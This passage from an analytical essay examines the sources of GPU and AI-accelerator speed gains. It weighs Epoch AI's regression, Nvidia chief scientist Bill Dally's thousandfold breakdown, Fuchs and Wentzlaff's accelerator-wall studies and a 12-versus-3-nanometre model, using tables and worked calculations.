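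More data would not solve this, because smaller transistors are one cause of higher core counts. The coefficient of −0.397 describes a shrink with the number of cores held fixed, so it excludes the benefit of the cores that designers usually add when transistors shrink. When Nvidia announced the largest Kepler chip, HPCwire (2012) compared its 2,880 cores with the 512 of its predecessor and attributed the increase to TSMC's new 28-nanometre process.

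Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn that correlation between the features may distort the coefficients, and that a linear regression should not be read as causal. Their summary calls smaller transistors "arguably the dominant" driver of GPU performance, which makes sense despite the 20% share if smaller transistors are also credited with the cores they made possible.

### Where the transistors came from

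According to an appendix on die size, the number of cores in the dataset doubled every 2.70 years and the number of transistors every 2.68 years. The average number of transistors per core therefore hardly changed, which means designers added cores by using more transistors rather than by using fewer for each core.

According to the appendix, the square of process size, which it uses as a measure of transistor area, halved every 3.23 years. If density doubled at that rate, node shrinks supplied 83% (2.68 / 3.23) of the growth in transistor count, and larger dies supplied the other 17%.

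However, 3.23 years is inconsistent with the appendix's figure for process size, which halved every 4.76 years. When a length halves, its square falls to a quarter, so the square must have halved twice in that time, or once every 2.38 years. The regression's yearly fall of 0.0633 in the logarithm also gives 4.76 years, and the appendix does not explain where the 3.23 comes from.

The correction matters because Epoch AI uses the 3.23 figure to justify leaving die size out of the model. It argues that the number of cores grew faster than transistors shrank, so the additional cores explain why dies grew, and including die size separately would count the same gain twice. With the correct figure, transistors shrank faster than the number of cores grew. Smaller transistors would have supplied 113% of the growth in transistor counts, and dies should have shrunk by about 3% a year. Yet according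 to the appendix, the average die roughly doubled in size within a decade.

The node labels are the most likely cause of the contradiction, because they fell faster than transistors shrank. Google's move from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process would have raised transistor density 5.2-fold if the labels were actual lengths. The transistor counts and maximum die areas of its TPU v3 and v4 suggest that density rose about 2.6-fold.

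A third estimate avoids the labels altogether by dividing the growth in transistor count by the growth in die size.

| Basis for the estimate | Density growth per decade | Die area growth per decade | Share of transistor growth from density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 3.23 years | 8.6× | 1.6× | 83% |
| Corrected 2.38 years | 18× | 0.7× | 113% |
| Transistor count and reported die growth | 6.6× | 2× | 73% |

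The last row is the most believable, although the doubling of die size is a rough figure and may not cover exactly the same years or chips. The mistaken 3.23 years happens to be closer to the last row than the corrected figure is.

These growth rates can also be used to estimate each of the four factors' shares without the regression. Transistor counts doubled every 2.68 years and speed every 2.34 years, so more transistors account for 2.34 / 2.68, or 87%, of the growth in speed. If 73% of the additional transistors came from density, the shares are about 64% for density, 23% for area, and 13% for clock rate and operations per transistor together. Density's share would still be larger than area's even if the die sizes were off by a fairly large amount. The share left for design is small partly because these figures cover only ordinary FP32 cores.

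The core count captures the effect of larger dies, as the Kepler chips show, so Epoch AI is right that a model predicting speed from core count needs no separate term for die size. But this means that part of the 80% attributed to cores is due to larger dies.

Another reason Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give for not worrying about die size is that a larger GPU costs more, so it does not offer more speed per dollar. This is reasonable for a buyer with a fixed budget. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, only slightly more slowly than speed, so most of the gain in speed did not come from selling more expensive chips.

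Their second reason, Pollack's rule, is weaker. Under this rule, performance grows with the square root of a processor's size, so a die ten times as large would be only about 3.2 times as fast. But the rule describes the gain from making a single core larger and more complex, and GPU designers mostly use extra area for more cores. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's own equation, multiplying the number of cores by ten multiplies performance by 10^0.919, or about 8.3.

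### Why Sun and colleagues credited the clock

Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, concluded instead that higher clock rates were the most important factor in the improvement of GPUs. Clock rates tripled, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, with the largest jump around 2016, when Nvidia released its Pascal generation. Larger dies and higher power limits also contributed. The power rating of flagship GPUs rose from about 150 to 300 watts, then levelled off as it approached what ordinary air and water cooling could handle.

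Little of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Sun and colleagues collected 1,929 GPUs released since 2000, and Epoch AI says that its set of 1,948 is based on theirs, though it starts in 2006 and runs two years longer. The methods differ much more. Sun and colleagues plotted speed together with power, clock rate and die size, and judged from the plots which factors had mattered. They did not fit a regression or consider core count as a possible driver of GPU speed. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared how well each of six features predicts speed on its own, and found that core count predicts it best and clock rate worst.

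A threefold rise in clock speed is also too small to be the main factor, since it equals only about 1.6 doublings. At the rate in Epoch AI's data, GPU performance doubled about 5.1 times in the twelve years from 2007 to 2019. If the clock speed rise took that whole period, it would account for about 31% of those doublings.

Even that may be too high, because the clock rate recorded for an older chip is not always the rate at which its cores ran. Before Kepler, the cores in Nvidia's chips ran at twice the graphics clock, according to Nvidia's white paper on the GTX 680, so a chip listed at 600 MHz could do arithmetic at 1.2 GHz. Starting from 1.2 GHz, the clock rate rose only 1.5-fold, which gives it a share of about 11%. AMD's cores did not run at a doubled clock, so the figure for the whole market should lie between 11% and 31%. The 20% that the regression assigns to process size falls within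 this range, as expected if process size is a proxy for clock rate.

Kepler also shows why core counts are hard to compare across generations. Nvidia replaced each fast core with two that ran at half the speed, which doubled the core count but left the arithmetic speed the same. According to *Inside Kepler* (Nyland and Jones, 2012), the two cores took up 1.8 times as much area as the old one but used 10% less power, and the clock circuitry used half as much power. The largest Kepler chip had 5.6 times as many cores as its predecessor, but at half the clock rate they could do only about 2.8 times as much arithmetic. This change may be one reason that the coefficient for cores is below 1 and that cores and clock rate together do not predict speed perfectly.

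The two studies agree more closely on the role of smaller transistors. Sun and colleagues found that node shrinks were essential to rising transistor counts and that larger dies were the second source. They also found that clock rates rose as processes shrank, so some of the gain they attribute to clock rates also came from the shrinks. They analyzed density using only chips made by TSMC, because foundries measure process size differently. Epoch AI's regression mixes foundries, which makes its process sizes even less reliable as a measure of density.

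### The forecast of a plateau

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used their equation to forecast the speed of the fastest GPUs. They extended the past trends in core count and process size until each reached an assumed limit. Their estimate of the process size limit had a median of about 1.5 nanometres, with most of the probability below 3. Once transistors stop shrinking in the model, the number of cores can grow only if each core has fewer transistors. They based the minimum on the GPUs in their data with the fewest transistors per core, which had about 600,000, or 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning. After core count reaches its limit too, the predicted speed stays flat.

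The calculation was repeated 1,000 times with different limits and trends in core count. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. In the model, the plateau starts between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32.

Today's accelerators have reached the lower end of that range. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's 2023 dataset, Nvidia's L40, reached about 90 TFLOP/s in FP32. Nvidia gives a figure of 130 TFLOP/s for Rubin, which has two dies. That is about 65 TFLOP/s per die, no more than the single-die H100.

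Each Rubin die has more than twice as many transistors as the H100, but Nvidia used the additional ones for purposes other than ordinary FP32 arithmetic. That choice, rather than a physical limit, is why FP32 speed might appear to have plateaued already. Rubin's 16-bit speed on its matrix units is four times the top of the forecast range. This doesn't refute the forecast, which excludes matrix units, but it means a plateau in FP32 need not slow AI work.

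The forecast also assumes that GPUs stay about the same size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that a larger GPU could hold proportionally more cores without changing the transistors. In their equation, adding a second die raises the performance limit by a factor of about 1.9. They also leave out chips that stack circuits vertically.

Designers have not begun to reduce the number of transistors per core, as the model predicts they will once transistors stop shrinking. The number rose from about 2.5 million in Kepler's largest chip to 4.7 million in the H100, because much of a modern accelerator consists of circuits other than ordinary cores. Designers could reverse this trend, but a customer training neural networks would gain little from a chip that replaced matrix units with more FP32 cores.

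The dates also depend on the node labels. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend the labels by arguing that they correlate closely with the smallest dimension of a transistor. That was true historically, but density also depends on the spacing of gates and wires, so the year the label reaches 1.5 is a poor guide to when density stops rising.

The forecast also depends on which GPUs are modelled. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu modelled the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the limits moved to 2034 and 2039, and the plateau rose to between 300 and 5,000 TFLOP/s. Together, the two forecasts imply that the median GPU will end up faster than the fastest, which is impossible. This happens because the speed of the median GPU doubled every 2.34 years and that of the fastest every 2.69, and the model extends both trends for a decade or more. They trust the forecast for the fastest GPUs more, since they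 think typical GPUs were still catching up.

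## Nvidia's own account of its thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes much more of the improvement to design than the regressions do. In August 2023, at the chip engineering conference Hot Chips, he compared the K20X, a data-centre GPU from 2012, with the H100. On his chart, the speed of a single chip at inference (running a trained model) rose from 3.94 to 4,000 TFLOP/s. His slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), attribute about 16× to number formats, 12.5× to complex instructions, 2.5× to the manufacturing process and 2× to sparsity. These factors multiply to 1,000×, and the three design factors (all but the manufacturing process) multiply to 400×.

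A thousandfold gain in ten years is one doubling a year. That is the pace of "Huang's law", which Merritt describes in *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a later post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt says IEEE Spectrum coined the name.

Nvidia's data sheets confirm the figures at both ends of the chart, but the two figures measure different things. The K20X figure is for FP32 on ordinary cores, while the H100 figure is for FP8 on matrix units and assumes structured sparsity. Without sparsity, the H100 figure would be half as high (Nvidia, 2024).

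### Why shorter numbers need much smaller circuits

A multiplier does long multiplication in binary, multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adding up the results. Two 16-bit integers need 16 × 16 = 256 of these one-bit products, and two 8-bit integers need 64, so halving the bits removes three-quarters of the work. An adder handles each bit position once, so halving the bits halves its work. Floating-point multipliers multiply just the fraction bits and add the exponents, but FP16 has about half as many fraction bits as FP32 (10 against 23), so the saving in multiplication is similar.

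Dally's slides give the energy and area of these circuits on an old 45-nanometre process. The energy figures come from his colleague Mark Horowitz.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Circuit area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |

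Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, counted each halving of the bits as a fourfold gain, or 16-fold for the two halvings from 32 bits to 8. An FP32 multiplier takes 4.7 times as much area as an FP16 one and uses 3.4 times as much energy. The energy figures roughly support the 16-fold total. An FP32 multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules, about 15 times the 0.3 picojoules used by an 8-bit multiplication followed by a 32-bit addition.

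On shipped chips, halving the number of bits only doubles the peak speed, as the rule of thumb predicts. Dally's earlier slides, *Deep Learning Hardware* (2022), list Nvidia's P100 at 10.6 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 21.3 in FP16. The Turing generation of 2018 reached 130 in FP16 and 261 in 8-bit integers. Together the two halvings gave a 4× gain, whereas quadrupling the speed each time would have given 16×. A likely reason is that a chip must also deliver the numbers to the multipliers, and the resources this takes are proportional to the number of bits. Comparing formats on one chip may also understate the gain, because the chip still has to hold the circuits for the longer format.

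The Next Platform split the same thousandfold gain into 4× from precision, 2.5× from the process and clock rate, and 100× from architecture. Crediting precision with 4× rather than 16× shifts a factor of four to architecture, and we can't tell from the total which figure is right.

Keeping a model accurate in shorter formats also takes extra work. Blackwell's NVFP4 format gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit to each 4-bit number. Because neighbouring numbers tend to be similar in size, a separate scale for each small group fits them more closely than one scale for a whole layer. Dally's researchers also clipped rare large values, so the 16 available levels lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. If so, part of the gain from FP4 comes from representing numbers better in four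 bits, although the arithmetic is still less precise than FP16.

### How matrix instructions spread the overhead

Before a core can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, again at 45 nanometres. A larger instruction spreads that energy over more operations.

| Instruction (FP16) | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
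|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add the result | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

With the simplest instruction, the core uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic. With the matrix instruction, most of the energy goes to arithmetic, and the total per operation falls 14-fold. Dally's slides list the overhead as 2,000% for the simplest instruction and 22% for the matrix instruction, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 2,000% is relative to the arithmetic alone. The 22% is close to the overhead's share of the total, and the equivalent figure relative to the arithmetic is 27%.

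The slides do not show how Nvidia arrived at 12.5× for complex instructions. The figure is close to the 14-fold saving in the table, but it is also exactly 1,000 divided by the product of the other three factors. Nvidia may therefore have calculated it that way, in which case it includes everything that made the chips faster apart from those three factors.

Nvidia's move from the P100 to the V100 in 2017 is a cleaner test, because both chips used 16-nanometre processes and only the V100 had matrix units. On Dally's chart, speed rose 5.9-fold, from 21.2 to 125 TFLOP/s in FP16. The specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* show that the transistor count rose only 1.4-fold, from 15.3 to 21.1 billion, and imply that the clock rate hardly changed. Operations per transistor per cycle therefore rose about fourfold, with the same number format and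 almost the same transistor density. This is strong evidence that matrix units brought a large gain without a node shrink.

Further gains of this kind can only be small. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

### What structured sparsity assumes

Structured sparsity requires two zeros in every four neighbouring weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and few trained models already meet this requirement. A developer therefore sets the two smaller weights in each group to zero, then trains the model further so that the remaining weights compensate. Software packs the remaining weights together and records their positions. When the model runs, the chip uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, then does an ordinary dense multiplication of half the length.

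The 4,000 TFLOP/s figure includes multiplications that the chip skips. The figure is fair only if a developer has pruned the model and it still works as well as the original. IEEE Spectrum's report of the talk, reposted by StatNano (2023), quotes Dally as saying that some networks can lose half or more of their neurons without becoming less accurate.

The fixed pattern is a response to earlier failures. Hardware that skips zeros wherever they occur has to keep track of irregular data, and Dally found that this overhead can easily outweigh the savings from skipping the arithmetic. He wrote that two experimental chips he had worked on, EIE and SCNN, brought only marginal gains for the system as a whole.

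### The same chips in the four-factor formula

The formula for peak speed gives a different breakdown of the gain. TechPowerUp lists 7.08 billion transistors and a 561-square-millimetre die for the K20X. Nvidia's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* lists 2,688 cores at 732 MHz. At two operations per core per cycle, that matches the 3.94 TFLOP/s on Dally's chart. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, and its matrix units run at about 1.83 GHz.

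The table shows the two accounts side by side. The entries in a row do not correspond to each other.

| Dally's cause | Gain | Log share | Factor in the formula | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | Operations per transistor per cycle | 36× | 52% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | Density | 7.8× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 13% | Clock rate | 2.5× | 13% |
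| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | Area | 1.45× | 5% |
| **Total** | **1,000×** | **100%** | **Total** | **1,015×** | **100%** |

Area, density and clock rate together account for a 28× gain, compared with 2.5× for process in Dally's list. Design's share therefore falls from 87% to 52%. Wccftech gives the area of the Kepler die as 551 square millimetres instead of 561, but using that figure changes the shares by less than half a percentage point.

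The difference comes almost entirely from the number of transistors, which rose 11-fold and which Dally doesn't list separately. His three design causes multiply to 400. In the formula, that 400 comes from having 11 times as many transistors, each doing about 36 times as many operations per cycle. Nvidia's engineers used each transistor much better, but they also had many more transistors to build matrix units with.

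The 52% figure still depends on the most favourable comparison of number formats. The next table keeps the K20X at FP32 and changes the figure used for the H100. Spheron, a cloud company, lists 67 TFLOP/s for the H100's ordinary FP32 cores, which implies a slightly faster clock speed for them than for its matrix units.

| H100 figure | Speedup over K20X | Area | Density | Clock | Operations per transistor per cycle |
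|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity | 1,015× | 5% | 30% | 13% | 52% |
| FP8, dense | 508× | 6% | 33% | 15% | 46% |
| FP16, dense | 251× | 7% | 37% | 17% | 40% |
| FP32 on ordinary cores | 17× | 13% | 72% | 35% | −21% |

The last row compares identical arithmetic, but it leaves out the matrix units, which use many of the new transistors. It therefore understates design's contribution, just as the first row overstates it. The middle rows are more relevant to most buyers, who can train or run models in 16 or 8 bits without pruning them. In those rows, design accounts for 40% to 46% of the gain, about half its share in Dally's list.

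### What "process" means in Dally's list

The 2.5× gain that Nvidia attributes to the manufacturing process happens to equal the rise in clock rate from 732 MHz to 1.83 GHz. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* objects that Dally counted only the faster clock and ignored density. IEEE Spectrum labelled the same factor "Moore's Law", but that term normally refers to density, which rose 7.8-fold.

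In his 2026 lecture, Dally said he used performance per watt to decide how much of the gain to attribute to process technology. Because voltage is almost constant, smaller transistors raise performance per watt much less than they raise density. In his 2022 slides, he also described process improvement in terms of falling capacitance, and he expected a factor of 2 to 2.5 from processes newer than 16 nanometres.

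He also defends a low figure by pointing to the spacing of the metal wires, which shrank a little less than threefold between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes. But that measures the shrink along a line, and wires run in both directions across a chip. If the spacing shrinks 2.8-fold each way, almost eight times as many circuits fit in the same area, which is close to the increase in density from the K20X to the H100.

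Part of the rise in clock rate also came from design rather than the process. Nvidia made the M40 of 2015 on the same 28-nanometre process as the K20X, yet its 3,072 cores and 6.84 TFLOP/s imply a clock of 1.11 GHz. That is 1.5 times the K20X's rate and, measured in doublings, nearly half of the rise from the K20X to the H100. Separating the factory's contribution from Nvidia's would require counting this part of the clock's share as design.

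### How far to accept his reading

The best argument for Dally's figure is that heat limits chips. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at the University of British Columbia, all computing has been limited by power since Dennard scaling ended, so energy efficiency determines performance. If that is right, the extra transistors helped little until designers reduced the energy each operation uses.

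As a rough calculation, suppose Nvidia had used the H100's transistors and clock rate only for more cores like the K20X's. Transistor count and clock rate alone would allow about 111 TFLOP/s, 28 times the K20X's 3.94. But the H100 is rated at 700 watts, three times the K20X's 235. With that much power and 2.5 times the K20X's performance per watt, the hypothetical chip could sustain only about 29 TFLOP/s, and most of its transistors would have to be idle at any moment.

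The H100's actual FP32 speed suggests that 2.5 is too low, though. Its ordinary cores peak at 67 TFLOP/s, 5.7 times as much per rated watt as the K20X. Some of this improvement came from better core design, as the M40 shows, and the chip may not sustain its peak at 700 watts. Even so, a chip built from ordinary cores could probably have used considerably more of the new transistors than the calculation implies.

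If Dally's four factors all measure energy efficiency, their product is also two to three times too high. Peak speed rose about 1,000-fold between the two chips, but power tripled, so peak speed per rated watt rose only about 340-fold, or 435-fold using the 300 watts his 2022 slides give for the Kepler chip. If the factors measure speed instead, the list leaves out the contribution of higher power, and 16× is too much for number formats that doubled the speed at each step. The slides mark all four as approximate, and the figures are better read as an engineer's estimate of which ideas mattered than as a measured breakdown.

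Dally also has an interest in the result. Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them, so an account that gives more of the credit to design favours Nvidia. Merritt credits the research team that Dally leads, more than 300 people, with helping to deliver the thousandfold gain. Anyone can check the speeds against the data sheets, but Dally's interest is a reason not to rely on his division of the credit without an independent check.

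His reading and the formula address different questions. Designers in 2012 would not have come near 1,000× with only the H100's transistors or only the new ideas. The transistors alone would have given them at most 28×, and probably much less because of heat. The new ideas alone, on the K20X's transistors and clock, could have given up to 36× by the formula, assuming that the designs would work as well on a smaller scale.

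### The 2026 update

In his Singapore lecture on 20 May 2026, Dally extended the chart to Blackwell and put the gain at 5,000× over twelve years. He attributed 32× to number formats, 3× to process, 2× to sparsity and 2× to the second die. These multiply to 384×, which leaves 13× for complex instructions. His explanation implies a gain of nearly 64× from number formats, rather than 32×, because it includes three halvings of number width, each giving a gain of four times, or "almost" four for the last.

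The end point is probably the 20 PFLOP/s that *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory* (Wright, 2024) gives for a single Blackwell GPU, which is 5,076 times the K20X's speed. This figure appears to include sparsity, because it is twice the 10 PFLOP/s that Nvidia quotes for dense FP4. Dally admitted that his team "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU, and said the gain per die was 2,500×.

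Adding the second die makes the list more complete, but it still leaves out most of the growth in transistor count. Nvidia says Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion transistors, the same as the first Blackwell chips and 29 times as many as the K20X. If the version rated at 20 PFLOP/s runs at about 2.1 GHz, as its FP16 speed suggests, density and area together supply 40% of the gain, the clock 12% and design 48%, compared with 79% for design using Dally's own factors. Area also contributes more than his 2×, because the K20X's die was only about 70% as large as one of Blackwell's.

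Asked whether this pace could continue, Dally said that going from FP32 to FP16 had been really easy and that going below FP4 would be harder. He still expects room for "a bunch of doublings". According to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026), he sees diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling and expects more of the gains to come from architecture. His account of past gains supports only part of that forecast, because the cuts in bits per number and in instruction overhead can't be repeated at the same scale.

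## Studies that separate the transistors from the design

Dally's list breaks down a past gain in peak speed, but it doesn't show how much faster chips would have become with better transistors alone, or how fast real programs run. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University estimated how fast each chip's transistors should have made it and compared that with its measured performance. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, instead models what happens to a single design when the factory switches to smaller transistors.

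### Dividing out the transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, write a chip's gain over an older chip as a product:

**gain = transistor-driven gain × specialization return**

The gain can be in any useful output, such as video frames per second or calculations per joule. The transistor-driven gain is the improvement expected from the chip's physical properties. Dividing the total gain by the transistor-driven gain gives the specialization return, which covers architecture and circuit design as well as compilers and better algorithms. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors should have made it eight times as fast, the specialization return is 1.25.

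To estimate the transistor-driven gain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Many makers of specialized chips don't publish transistor counts, so they fitted a curve that predicts the count from the chip's area and node label:

**transistors = 4.99 billion × (area in mm² / node² in nm²)^0.877**

For Nvidia's A100, an 826-square-millimetre chip made on a 7-nanometre process, the curve gives 59 billion transistors, close to the actual 54.2 billion. It is less accurate for some older chips, such as the K20X of 2012, for which it gives 3.7 billion, about half the true number. Using the curve to compare these two chips would therefore overstate the growth in transistors and understate the specialization return.

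Fuchs and Wentzlaff then adjusted for how much faster and more efficient transistors become at newer nodes, using published scaling equations. Finally, they capped the number of transistors that can work at once, using curves fitted to the rated power of real chips. The cap has a large effect on big chips. By their estimate, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nanometres, but only about 300 times if limited to 800 watts.

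### Games, Bitcoin and neural networks

The table gives their main results for speed. The log shares follow from the published gains.

| Chips compared | Total gain | Specialization return | Log share of specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs of 2011–2017, frame rates in five game tests | 4.2× to 5.9× | 0.95× to 1.44× | −4% to 21% |
| GPU generations from 65 to 16 nm, average over games | 13× to 16× | 1.0× to 1.6× | 0% to 18% |
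| Bitcoin-mining chips from 130 to 16 nm, speed per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× | 8% |
| Neural networks on FPGAs at 28 and 20 nm | 9× and 24× | up to 6× | see below |

Bitcoin mining chips are the clearest case. They compute one fixed function, SHA-256, as many times as possible, which leaves designers little to improve once they have a good circuit. Of a 510-fold total gain, better transistors account for 307-fold. The best-known algorithmic trick, ASICBoost, gave a one-time gain of 20%. Specialization had brought large gains earlier, when mining moved from ordinary processors to dedicated chips. The best mining chips did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as the original CPU. About 600-fold of that came after the first dedicated chips, so those first chips were about 1,000 times better than the CPU.

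The GPU results are weaker evidence about AI because they are based on frame rates in games and end with Pascal, the generation Nvidia released just before it introduced matrix units. Frame rates also depend on the CPU and on software outside the GPU. Still, after many years of design work, the newest of these GPUs got about as much performance out of their transistors as the oldest.

For neural networks, Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared published implementations of two image-recognition networks on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. Speed rose 24-fold for the smaller network, AlexNet, and ninefold for VGG-16, while specialization returns rose by up to sixfold for both. Some of the improvement came from algorithms, such as a transform that reduces the number of multiplications in small image filters. The fastest designs did not have the highest returns and were faster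 mainly because they used more of the FPGA, so the sixfold figure can't be read as specialization's share of the 24-fold gain. The data also span only four years of an immature field.

In a February 2019 post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, the two researchers wrote that returns from specialization were still improving in deep learning. They expected this to end as the field matured.

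### Why specialization should run out

They start from the idea that a given calculation has only so many good layouts on a fixed number of transistors. They draw a calculation as a network in which each operation can start only when the results it needs are ready. Designers can speed it up by running operations in parallel, but only until every operation that is ready has its own circuit. After that, the longest chain of dependent operations determines how long the calculation takes. Designers can also merge several operations into one special circuit. At the extreme, the circuit is a table of every possible answer, but a table for 32 bits of input would need more than four billion entries. Simplifying the circuits, for example by using shorter numbers, has limits too.

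Fuchs and Wentzlaff then simulated accelerators for 16 tasks, including encryption, sorting and matrix multiplication, at nodes from 45 to 5 nanometres. Parallel circuits produced most of the gain in speed, and smaller transistors produced most of the gain in energy efficiency. Designers need more transistors to build more parallel circuits, so both gains would slow once the number of transistors available stopped growing. The "accelerator wall" is the performance of the best chips made after that point.

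In 2019 the industry's roadmap ended at the 5-nanometre node. Fuchs and Wentzlaff extended the trend of the best chips to that node and predicted that GPUs would become 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast in games, neural-network FPGAs 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast, and Bitcoin miners 2 to 20 times as fast per unit of area. The low ends assume that performance rises with the logarithm of physical capability, and the high ends assume that it rises in proportion, a choice that changes the Bitcoin prediction tenfold.

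### AI chips since 2019

Transistor budgets are still growing. Nvidia's 2017 V100 had 21.1 billion transistors, while Rubin, made on a 3-nanometre process, has 336 billion. The central prediction, that accelerators will stop improving when transistor budgets stop growing, has therefore yet to be tested.

The power limits in the model have turned out too strict. At 400 watts, the highest of the four fitted curves allows the equivalent of 24 billion transistors running at 1 GHz. The A100, rated at 400 watts, has 54.2 billion running at 1.41 GHz, equivalent to 76 billion at 1 GHz. The H100 reaches almost five times what the curve allows. Forecasts for large chips based on these curves would have been too low.

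The pattern behind the prediction does fit Nvidia's AI chips. Operations per transistor per cycle, the design term in the formula for peak speed, is a simple version of the specialization return that doesn't adjust for power. The next table shows it for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The V100's clock rate comes from a summary of Nvidia's *H100 white paper*, and the newest chips' clock rates are uncertain here too.

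| Step | Speed | Transistors × clock | Operations per transistor per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 1.4× | 4.1× |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 2.4× | 1.05× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3× | 2.7× | 0.84× |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.8× | 2.0× | 0.88× |

Matrix units brought a fourfold gain in one step. In the four steps since, speed rose 32-fold, but operations per transistor per cycle rose only 1.3-fold. Bitcoin miners also had one large gain from a new kind of circuit, followed by growth that depends on transistors. Operations per transistor per cycle have levelled off less in 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia now favours, rising 2.7-fold between the A100 and Rubin.

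Google's chip designers disagree with the prediction. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) write in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall". They report that peak speed per TPU rose about 100-fold between 2017 and 2025, though this compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2017 with 8-bit in 2025, and the gain in 16-bit arithmetic alone is 50-fold. The speed of the largest connected system rose 3,600-fold, which includes a 36-fold rise in the number of chips.

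Neither figure tests the wall, because the Google team does not divide out the transistors' contribution. Their account supports Fuchs and Wentzlaff, since it describes an architecture that has stayed largely the same since TPU v2 and has gained mainly from more and larger components, which denser logic made possible. Ironwood, the newest chip they cover, also has two compute dies. The TPU v5p of 2023 has four times as many multipliers as the v2, and its peak speed implies a clock 2.5 times as fast. Those two changes account for its entire tenfold gain in 16-bit speed. A stable architecture lets software written for one generation work well on the next, but it does not get much more arithmetic from each transistor.

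Wentzlaff has since stopped assuming a final node and now assumes slower progress. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models eight future nodes, from 3 nanometres to one labelled A1.8. To keep up past gains with current approaches, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. These figures come from modelling a set of benchmarks and don't forecast what companies will build. The prediction is now that each further gain will cost more, rather than that gains will suddenly stop.

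### What a specialization return of 1 means

Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that it is hard for designers to keep the specialization return at 1, because a chip with many more transistors needs a new architecture and new programming methods to use them equally well. Their method still attributes the resulting speed to the transistors. If Nvidia had put the H100's 80 billion transistors into a poor design, the specialization return would have fallen below 1, but the gain attributed to transistors would have been just as large.

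The method can therefore show that speed kept pace with transistors, but it can't show what would have happened without the design work, or what designers would do if they stopped getting more transistors. Companies that expect a new node every few years have little reason to spend years improving their designs for the old one.

The specialization return is also a remainder, like the last factor in the formula for peak speed, so any error in estimating the transistors' contribution changes it. Because it includes the effects of software and algorithms, a high return does not prove that the chip itself was better.

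### One design at 12 and 3 nanometres

*Defying Moore* avoids the remainder by keeping the design fixed and changing only the transistors. It starts at 12 nanometres because US export controls restrict China's access to 7 nanometres and below, and because, by its estimates, the cost of a transistor falls much more slowly at newer nodes. The aim was to find out how much AI performance a designer gives up by staying at the older node.

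Their model sorts a program's running time into three parts. Some operations wait mainly for data from memory, some keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and the rest are too small or irregular to do either and wait on delays within the chip. The speedup follows Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a task leaves the time for the other parts unchanged:

**speedup = 1 / (r_bw / s_bw + r_c / s_c + r_l / s_l)**

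The r terms are the shares of the original running time for bandwidth, compute and latency, respectively, and each s is the speedup of that part.

The researchers estimate that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres on a die of the same size lets 6.7 times as much computing circuitry fit and run 2.165 times as fast, so compute speeds up 14.5-fold. Latency-bound work speeds up about 2.6-fold, the square root of the increase in circuitry. Memory bandwidth stays the same, so work limited by it does not speed up.

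With 26% of the time in bandwidth, 64% in compute and 10% in latency, values the researchers consider typical of large language models, the calculation is:

- Bandwidth: 0.26 / 1 = 0.260
- Compute: 0.64 / 14.5 = 0.044
- Latency: 0.10 / 2.6 = 0.038
- Total: 0.342 of the original time, a speedup of 2.9×

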